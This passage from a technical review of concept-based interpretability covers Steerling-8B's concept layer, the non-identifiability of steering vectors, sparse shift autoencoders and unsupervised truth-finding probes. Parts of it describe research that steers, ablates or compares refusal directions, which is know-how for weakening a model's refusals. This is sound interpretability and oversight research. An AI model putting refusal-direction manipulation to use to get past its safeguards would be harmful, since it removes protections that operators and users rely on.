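1. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters wrote short tags for 44 million passages of text. For a passage about the Pokémon games, they included "gaming", "informational-guide" and "streaks".
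2. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups. The same Mistral model rated how well the tags in each group belonged together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 groups.
3. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. The researchers then used a similarity measure to find near-duplicates, and a model wrote a single name for each merged set.
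4. The researchers trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages to assign concepts from the finished list. They ran it on the whole collection of training text, about 11 billion passages.

About 33,600 of the list's 33,732 entries came from these groups. The researchers defined the rest directly: about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories related to alignment. For these entries, they gave a model a passage and a list of candidates and asked it which applied.

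Steerling therefore departs from the original argument, in which people decide which concepts exist. People designed the procedure and set its thresholds, but a model proposed almost the entire list. It resembles the discovery methods, except that it finds concepts in text instead of activations and fixes their names before training the language model.

People checked small samples. In one study of 100 concepts, nine annotators saw words typical of a concept, without its name, and suggested names of their own. They said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts.

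That is good evidence for the names, but a well-named concept can still have wrong labels. A model judge rated the relevance of the final labels to their passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for the labels that came more directly from Mistral's tags. The researchers count a score of 2 or more as a success, but a 2 means only that the concept is minimally present. On small samples of the earlier labels, people rated relevance about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. A typical label therefore seems relevant but may refer to a minor part of the passage.

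The three methods use very different numbers of labels:

| | Sparse Concept Anchoring | AlignSAE | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts on the list | 1 (red) | 6 | 33,732 |
| Human labels in training | None | None | None |
| Machine or rule-based labels in training | About 83 | One relation and one answer per question | Concept labels for about 11 billion passages, and finer labels for 400 million tokens |
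| Used only for checking | Exact colour values | Known answers to the questions | Model ratings, and human ratings of small samples |

Only the colour experiment achieved control with few labels of any kind. Steerling replaces human labels with a vast number of machine labels.

### The concept layer

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in several missing tokens at a time instead of always predicting the next one. Its concept layer sits between the transformer's final activation h and the step that scores possible tokens. The layer splits h into three parts:

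h = k + u + r

Here k is the sum of the listed concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active that concept is. u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unlisted concepts, which the model learns on its own. The residual r is the rest of h, so h = k + u + r. A token's score is h·w, where w is the token's output weights, so the score is exactly k·w + u·w + r·w.

Suppose that h is (4, 3) and that w is (2, 1) for the word "court", which gives a score of 11. If k is (1, 1), u is (2.5, 1.5) and r is (0.5, 0.5), then the listed concepts (k) contribute 3 points, the unlisted concepts (u) contribute 6.5 and the remainder (r) contributes 1.5. Listed and unlisted concepts together account for 9.5 of the 11 points, or 86%, but the listed concepts alone account for only 27%.

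Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the concept layer accounts for more than 84% of the contribution to token scores, and the technical report gives 87.6%. Both figures combine the listed concepts with unlisted ones, so they don't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. The unlisted concepts outnumber the listed ones by three to one, and somebody would still have to name them.

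The residual also weakens the earlier claim that every prediction has to pass through concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) made that claim about a design without a residual. In later tests on a smaller model, removing the residual during training reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 36% to 31%, so the researchers kept it. With the residual, the three parts always add up to the original activation, which means the model can still use information outside the concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the concepts carry most of the information those tests require.

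### How the labels shape the layer

The labels say which concepts appear in a passage but not which tokens express them. Training therefore combines the model's estimates for the individual tokens:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the estimated probability that a token expresses the concept, and P is the probability that at least one does. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the passage has the label, the loss pushes P towards 1.

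The loss that Ismail and colleagues give pushes P towards 0 when a label is missing, although they say a missing label means "unknown", not "absent". If the labelling model overlooks a concept, training therefore discourages Steerling from detecting it. Two further terms train the unlisted concepts to account for what the listed ones leave out and discourage overlap between the two groups.

An experiment on the smaller model shows how much the machine labels matter. Early in training, the researchers pass the labelled concepts to the output step in place of the model's own estimates. They phased out this substitution completely in one version and kept it half the time in another. A model judge then rated how well the words that each concept promotes match its name. The rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when the substitution was phased out and reached about 3.7 when it was kept, though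 both versions performed the same on ordinary language tests. The model can evidently learn to write equally well with concepts that fit their names poorly, so good performance doesn't show that the names are right.

A forum post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The strongest form of this objection is wrong, because changing k changes the token scores whenever k·w changes. But the listed concepts could still have little influence compared with the unlisted ones, or carry information that their names don't describe. The exact calculation also covers only the last step, not why the 32 layers before it activated a particular concept, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explicitly does not claim that people can understand the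 whole model.

This approach also has practical drawbacks. AlignSAE can be added to a finished model, whereas Steerling's developers had to choose the list before training, and the main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2–67.3% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but those models differ in many other ways. In more controlled comparisons, the researchers found that small models performed slightly worse with the layer than without it, and that the gap did not grow with scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that larger models separated their concepts better and matched them more closely to their names.

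### Looking up a direction and steering with it

A user steers Steerling by choosing a listed concept and adding its direction to the activations at the positions the model has yet to fill in. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised a model judge's average score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

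The later technical report did include prompting, in a test of 72 randomly chosen concepts. The judge scored the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. A concept score of 1 means weak or indirect evidence of the concept.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
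| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept appear more strongly in the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, did not become active at any steering strength, even though each had a name, a fixed place in the model and labels in the training text. Knowing where a concept is supposed to be was not enough to control it.

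According to the researchers, this happened because the model had never encountered an added direction during training. They introduced four short phases of steering practice on about 400 million tokens, with labels showing which tokens expressed a concept. They added the concept's direction at those tokens and trained the model to activate the concept and produce words typical of it. In a matched experiment, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left performance on five benchmarks almost unchanged. The improvement depended on more detailed labels than the passage labels used in the main training.

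When the researchers pushed a model away from academic and commercial publishing by subtracting that concept's direction, words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The researchers now lower the scores only of words that the concept makes more likely. This prevents one off-target effect, but the concept's name did not indicate that the effect would occur.

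The steering scores do not show whether other concepts change too, because the judge rated only the target concept and the quality of the text. The judge in the technical report was also the Mistral model that had tagged the original passages and named the concepts. If Mistral tags a concept wrongly, a model trained on those tags could learn the same mistake and still get high scores from Mistral. Human ratings of the steered text, based on definitions that people wrote independently, would better test whether Steerling expresses the concepts its users intend.

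## Do the data single out one direction for a concept?

Methods that use labelled pairs, opposite words or concept lists all produce a direction. To treat it as the direction for politeness, for example, researchers have to show that no other direction fits the same evidence equally well. Statisticians call this the question of identifiability. A set of concepts is identifiable if enough data would single out the true ones, apart from their order and scale, which are harmless ambiguities.

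When concepts are not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help. The missing information has to come from labels, a different kind of data, or an assumption about how the concepts work. A method that uses fewer labels therefore relies more on its data and its assumptions.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that every text has a politeness score p and a formality score f. The two scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new scores:

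u = (p + f)/√2 and w = (p − f)/√2

u and w are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a researcher who sees only the texts cannot tell whether p and f or u and w produced them. The difference matters for control, because raising u by 1 while holding w fixed raises both politeness and formality by 0.71.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem affects any set of two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow a bell curve. There are always infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that each new factor depends on all the old ones but the data look exactly the same. An unlabelled method therefore needs assumptions about the model to settle on one solution, and assumptions about the data for that solution to be the right one.

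The theorem does not rule out success when the assumptions are good. To test existing methods, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good runs without the true labels. Clark had a similar difficulty with AntiPaSTO's failed runs.

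### Different vectors with the same effect

A label for politeness removes the confusion between p and u. But even when a steering vector comes from labelled pairs, other vectors might change the model's output in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many do. They call a steering vector identifiable only if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs for every prompt and every steering strength.

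Their proof starts from an approximation. When an experimenter adds a small multiple α of a vector v to an activation, the model's scores for the next token change by about

αJ(x)v

The matrix J(x), which depends on the prompt x, describes how strongly each score responds to each entry of the activation. Its null space is the set of vectors it maps to zero. If v₀ is in the null space, then J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

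Suppose an activation has three entries and, for one prompt, the scores of two tokens depend only on the first two. Adding either (2, 1, 0) or (2, 1, 5) to the activation then raises the scores by 2 and 1, although the two vectors point about 66 degrees apart.

This argument applies to one prompt at a time, but the definition covers every prompt. Suppose that for a second prompt the two scores depend on the first and third entries. The first vector then changes the scores by 2 and 0, while the second changes them by 2 and 5. Two vectors have the same effect on every prompt only if their difference lies in every prompt's null space. The null spaces of these two prompts share only the zero vector, so no other vector has the same effect as the first on both.

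Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this requirement and say that prompts share a null space because the model's weights determine it, but they assume this without measuring it. The shape of J doesn't guarantee that a null space exists either, because J has only a few thousand columns but a row for every token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. The proposition therefore holds if some direction has no effect at all on the model's output, and experiments would have to show whether real models have such a direction.

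To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations from 200 prompts, counted the directions along which these varied noticeably, and treated the rest as null. They found 57 to 63 such directions among the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 116 to 139 among the 2,048 of a Qwen model with 3 billion. But steering along a direction could still have a strong effect even if activations rarely vary along it. The number of prompts also limits the count. If each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of Qwen's dimensions would have looked null regardless of their effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against J itself.

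### Testing the claim with random perturbations

The researchers also tested the claim on the models' behaviour. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a mean difference from 50 pairs of prompts built from templates. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to that difference, and compared the steered text with and without the addition on 100 new prompts. Existing classifiers scored the traits, so nobody labelled the outputs by hand.

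The measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Cohen's d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen over ten random vectors per trait.

How much this shows depends on the length of the steering vector. If the steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, so similar behaviour is unsurprising. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath report a fairer test, which measured how far a random vector as long as the steering vector moved the scores for the next token. Depending on the trait and model, it moved them 54–105% as far as the steering vector had, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

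The researchers draw a different conclusion from this test because they use another comparison. They replaced the steering vector v with a random vector r of the same length, and found that adding the perpendicular vector had only 0.47 to 0.73 times the effect of this replacement. But the replacement changes the activation by r − v, which is √2 times as long as v when the two are at right angles. If every direction affected the output equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73, about what a model with no null space would give.

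Two sentiment vectors for the Llama model were computed from the same examples, one as the mean difference and the other by principal component analysis. Their cosine similarity was −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, yet the texts they produced differed in sentiment by a d of only 0.19. Across all five traits and both models, the two methods' vectors had cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 and differed in effect by less than 0.27.

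Two vectors can have similar effects because both worked or because neither did. If sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two vectors lead to averages of 0.52 and 0.50, d is 0.1. If the unsteered average was 0.20, both vectors had a large effect. If it was 0.49, neither did much, and their agreement is not evidence about sentiment. An experimenter has to compare each vector with the unsteered model as well to tell these cases apart. The negative sign of the cosine is also hard to interpret, because principal component analysis does not determine which end of its direction is positive.

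Some of the paper's other results go against the claim. When the researchers tested steering on different kinds of prompt, the random perturbation changed truthfulness and agreeableness by a d of about 0.7 on prompts like those used to find the vector. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but more noise would normally make d smaller, because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

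Other experiments suggest that perpendicular parts of a steering vector do matter. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* describes a test in which researchers measured, for each prompt, how asking for the concept directly changed the activation. They split the steering vector into a part along this change and a part perpendicular to it, then shrank the perpendicular part. After that, the concept appeared, and the text broke down, only at higher steering strengths. Here the part is perpendicular to a different direction than in the random test, but the result shows that a component with no obvious link to the target can alter the outcome.

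Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore have reasonable evidence that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but they have not shown that the vectors produce the same outputs, which their definition requires.

### Different vectors, shared circuits

Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still act on the same parts of a model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied this for refusal, using harmful and harmless prompts from existing datasets. For each of two small models, they found one vector by taking the mean difference, one by making example responses more probable, and one by preference training. At the same layer, the three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

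The researchers then looked for each vector's circuit, the connections in the model that carry its effect to the output. They estimated how much the effect depended on each connection, kept the most important ones, and set the others to their unsteered values. With the mean difference, keeping about 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect.

The circuits for the three methods overlapped by about 90% or more, and a vector from one method still worked well through a circuit found with another. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85–96% of the vectors' entries to zero and keep most of the effect, and the remaining entries overlapped between methods more than chance would explain.

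This supports a limited form of non-uniqueness. Much of each vector is unnecessary for refusal, so no vector as a whole is the direction for refusal, but the vectors found by different methods seem to share part of what produces it. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two methods have found different concepts. Cheng and colleagues chose refusal partly because it is easy to steer, and they warn that some of their findings may not apply to other concepts.

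Whether two directions produce the same behaviour can also depend on how closely the behaviour is examined. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline, such as harmful ones, incomplete ones, and ones beyond its abilities. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. All 11 increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, but some led the model to cite a policy, while others made it ask for missing information or deflect the question.

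These directions look equivalent if we only count refusals, although a user would easily tell their effects apart. The counts were also close to their maximum at the strengths Joad and colleagues report, which would hide smaller differences. When they removed the direction for harmful requests instead of adding it, the model still refused about 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. So the directions do not all represent the same thing. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a cone of directions that control refusal.

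Steering is still useful as evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats a consistent change in behaviour as evidence that the representation along the steered direction influences that behaviour. That inference can be sound even when many other directions would have produced the same change. But the change does not show that the model has a single direction for the concept and that the experimenter has found it.

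### Learning from pairs that differ in several ways

Some methods do come with a proof that they find the true concepts without labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of texts in which several unknown concepts may change at once, and nobody has to say which ones changed. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" is paired with "ugly grey round metallic frame", so the description, colour and texture change while the shape and the object stay the same.

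The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and trains a form of sparse autoencoder on the result, δ, instead of on whole activations. If s is the list of feature strengths, which can be negative here, and the matrix Q holds the learned directions, training minimises the average of

‖δ − Qs‖²

while keeping the average number of non-zero strengths at or below a limit β. The difference between two similar texts involves far fewer concepts than a whole activation does.

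Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and β equal to the true average number of changes per pair, the learned directions match the true ones up to order and scale. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Concepts are linear. Each has a fixed direction, and δ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount its concept changed.
2. Among the concepts that ever change within a pair, no direction is a combination of the others. There can therefore be no more of these concepts than there are entries in an activation.
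3. Taken together, the changes cover every dimension of the concept space. This fails if, for example, two concepts always change in the same proportion.
4. The changes are varied enough. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others. The amounts must also vary continuously, with no fixed rule linking them.

The second assumption avoids a problem that *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* describes. If three concepts had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (2, 2) could come from a change in the third concept or from equal changes in the first two. A language model may well have more concepts than dimensions. Joshi and colleagues work with differences, so they can leave out every concept that stays fixed within each pair, even if it varies between pairs.

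### An example with politeness and formality

Suppose politeness has the direction (3, 1) and formality has the direction (1, 2). Someone collects pairs of texts in which the more polite text is always more formal by the same amount. The difference between the two texts in each pair is then a multiple of (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3).

No method that sees only these pairs can separate the two concepts, even with labels. Labels also could not separate honesty from brevity when the honest examples were shorter. Here, the mean difference is a multiple of (4, 3) for both concepts. These pairs violate the third assumption, so separating the concepts requires different pairs.

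Now suppose both concepts still change in every pair, but in varying proportions. The differences include (5, 5), from one unit of politeness and two of formality, and (7, 4), from two units of politeness and one of formality. The third assumption now holds, but any two non-parallel directions can rebuild every difference with at most two active features, so the limit on active features does not favour the true directions. People could separate the concepts by rating how much each one changed, but not by marking which text was more polite.

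Adding pairs in which only one concept changes solves the problem. The table compares the true directions with an alternative set, (3, 1) and (4, 3), which mixes formality with politeness.

| Pair | Change in politeness | Change in formality | Difference | Features needed with the true directions | Features needed with the rival set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | (6, 2) | 1 | 1 |
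| 3 | 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | (3, 6) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | (5, 5) | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | (7, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The rival set uses two features to rebuild pair 3, as (4, 3) − (3, 1), while the true directions use one. With β set to 1.33, the true directions meet the limit exactly, but the rival set exceeds it.

Both kinds of single change are necessary. Without pairs 3 and 4, the rival set would do as well as the true one, so the method would find politeness but could still mix it into formality. The requirement is easier to meet with three or more concepts. For example, if length also varied, pairs that changed exactly two of the three concepts would be enough, as long as every combination of two occurred.

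The example also shows why the amounts have to vary. Suppose there were only three pairs, with differences (3, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 3). The true directions would need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 features, and the rival set would also need 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The rival set would need only one feature for the third pair because the two concepts happened to change by equal amounts. If the amounts vary continuously, such coincidences have probability zero.

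The general proof uses the same reasoning. A solution that rebuilds every difference perfectly must use the true directions or mixtures of them. A feature that mixes concepts is active whenever any of them changes, because the fourth assumption rules out exact cancellations. In some pairs, one of the concepts changes and the other does not, so the mixed feature is active more often than a pure one. Any mixing therefore raises the average above β.

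Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, get this information from the order of the tokens rather than from pairs. They assume that concepts at one token influence those at later tokens, that few concepts are directly linked, and that these influences vary enough to tell the concepts apart. Under these and some technical conditions, they also prove that concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. To apply the theory, they assume that the random part of each concept does not follow a bell curve, because a bell curve would allow the same kind of mixing as in the u and w example.

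### How well the guarantee holds in practice

Joshi and colleagues tested their method on the last layer of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They matched the learned features to known concepts as favourably as possible, then measured how strongly each feature correlated with its concept. A perfect score is 1. The first four datasets below contain pairs of words, and the others contain longer text.

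| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Gender | 0.902 | 0.854 | 0.868 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| English and French, or English and German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
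| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.973 |

The new method beat ordinary sparse autoencoders on every dataset, most clearly when the two concepts were related. But a probe trained with labels did better than the new method on all four sets of longer text, and by a wide margin on sycophancy and refusal. The language and gender datasets, and TruthfulQA by the researchers' count, are also weak tests of the theorem because each varies only one concept, so there is no second concept to separate it from.

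The experiments also depart from the proof's conditions. A change from English to French is hard to describe as a continuously varying amount. The researchers also replaced the count of active features with the sum of their sizes, which is easier to optimise. They didn't know the true number of changes, so they chose β by looking for settings at which runs with different random seeds agreed. This needs no labels, but several runs can give the same wrong answer.

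The theorem also assumes that the number of features equals the number of concepts that change. In a separate test on the word pairs, the identifiability score was about 0.99 when this was true and between 0.70 and 0.76 when there were more features than concepts. But steering improved with the extra features, as measured by how closely each learned direction matched the true change in activation, so a low identifiability score does not always mean poor control. The theorem also does not cover salience, or how strongly a feature stands out in a dataset, which can affect what a method finds from a limited sample.

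### What the theorem leaves to people

In the example, the method might return the politeness direction as (3, 1), (6, 2) or (−3, −1), and might list it first or second. All of these count as correct, because the permitted changes of scale include negative ones. But adding (−3, −1) makes a text less polite. The correlation score does not reflect this difference either, because it uses absolute values.

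Somebody therefore has to name each direction and find out which way it points. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each direction to the model's activations in turn and reading the resulting text. In their own experiment on gender, they instead chose the direction that correlated most strongly with the gender labels in a collection of biographies, then counted male and female pronouns in the steered text. This selection relied on judgement about an individual concept, although training had not.

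Labelled text alone may not be enough to determine a direction's sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction can score higher on texts that contain a concept yet suppress that concept when used for steering. Calibrating the sign therefore requires testing the effect of steering.

Choosing the pairs is also a human input, because the method cannot find a direction for a concept that never changes within a pair. For the word pairs, the researchers chose which concepts would vary and in what combinations. One dataset has equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, or both, which is the arrangement the politeness example needs. The pairs for refusal and sycophancy came from existing benchmarks that researchers had designed to isolate those behaviours.

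Joshi and colleagues write that users could pair prompts from a dataset at random, which would remove most of this work, but they ran their evaluation on purpose-built pairs. Two unrelated prompts may differ in hundreds of ways, which makes the changes less sparse and the second assumption harder to satisfy. Checking the fourth assumption directly requires knowing which concepts changed in which pairs. People who write the pairs themselves can know this in advance, but if they sampled the pairs at random, they would have to label at least some of them.

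## Do label-free methods find the concept that was asked for?

Even if every assumption in Joshi and colleagues' proof held, their method would return a set of unnamed concepts, but a user usually wants a particular one. Much of the research on this problem concerns truth. If researchers could find a direction for truth without labels, they could check a model's answers to questions that people cannot answer. Label-free methods can also use the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

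### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this regularity into a training signal. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true, but nobody marks which.
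2. Run the model on both versions and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the constant difference between the two words.
4. Train a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability that the version is true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".

Training minimises the average of

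(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

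Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have this structure. Across ten datasets and five models, their probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for the models' bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put a list of absurd answers before the questions. For one model, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the label-free probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

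One result already suggested that the logic of truth contributed little to the method's accuracy. Principal component analysis of the differences between the two versions, with no consistency or confidence term, was right 70.1% of the time.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not single out truth, because a probe can minimise it by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Such a probe sets p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 if the question mentions an animal, and p₊ to 0 and p₋ to 1 if it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Yet the probe answers "Yes" to every question that mentions an animal, whatever the right answer is.

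A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and replace p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ on whichever questions you like. The loss stays the same, as it does in the table when 0.9 and 0.1 change places, so the answers can follow any pattern at all. (The general proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can use only features that the activations encode along some direction. Which of these features it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason why these should favour truth, though experiments are needed to show whether they do in practice.

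### Banana and Shed

In one of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair contained two versions of the same review, one followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive and the other by a statement that it was negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

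The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. Principal component analysis and a simple clustering method sorted the reviews by their last word instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, but many of its probes perfectly separated reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Probes trained on labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

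The word had an effect even though both versions of a review end with the same one, which subtraction should remove. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" can depend on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows.

Suppose that each difference has two entries. The first reflects the wording, and the second is 1 if "positive" is the right answer and −1 if it is not:

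| Last word | Review | Difference | Minus the overall average, (3, 0) | Minus the average for that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | (5, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Banana | Negative | (5, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Shed | Positive | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shed | Negative | (1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

After the usual normalisation, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Principal component analysis therefore picks the first entry and sorts the reviews by their last word.

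Contrast-consistent search tends to favour the same directions. Let X and Y be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair onto some direction. Both have an average of 0, so

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The two squared terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which allows confident answers. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the answers consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low loss, whatever concept it represents. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would, which fits this explanation.

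Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They told the model that a character called Alice was an expert, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers also point out that the probes may have tracked only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end, rather than her beliefs.

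### Normalising within groups

The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the averages for "Banana" and "Shed" separately. This leaves only the entry for the right answer. Laurito and colleagues do this without knowing which words are the distraction. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the difference between the true and the false version, and group pairs with similar averages. They then normalise each group separately.

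On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy with random words from 53% to 77% for contrast-consistent search and from 51% to 81% for principal component analysis. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, contrast-consistent search improved from 56% to 77%, but principal component analysis only from 68% to 69%. Most of the original probes in this model were close to chance on the sentiment, yet few had followed Alice's opinion, so a probe can evidently miss the intended concept without finding the obvious alternative.

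### A professor, punctuation and politics

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some methods trained probes without labels, some trained them on labelled easy questions, and others used only prompts.

In the first test, the model saw a school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and had to judge which was correct. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and changed it in a way unrelated to correctness. They added a line saying that a professor had reached the same answer, added extra punctuation, or changed the tense. Adding the professor line lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original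 accuracy when the punctuation was added, and within 2 when the tense was changed.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature. They did not measure salience separately, so their explanation fits the result but is untested. In ordinary text, a professor's answer is evidence, so the added line may have caused part of the drop by changing the model's own estimate of which solution was correct. Even a probe that read this estimate perfectly would then lose accuracy.

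That explanation does not fit the second test, which used LIAR, a set of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement is labelled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still agreed more with political leaning than with correctness. A model of this size may lack the information needed to judge a politician's claim, but that alone would make the answers unrelated to either label.

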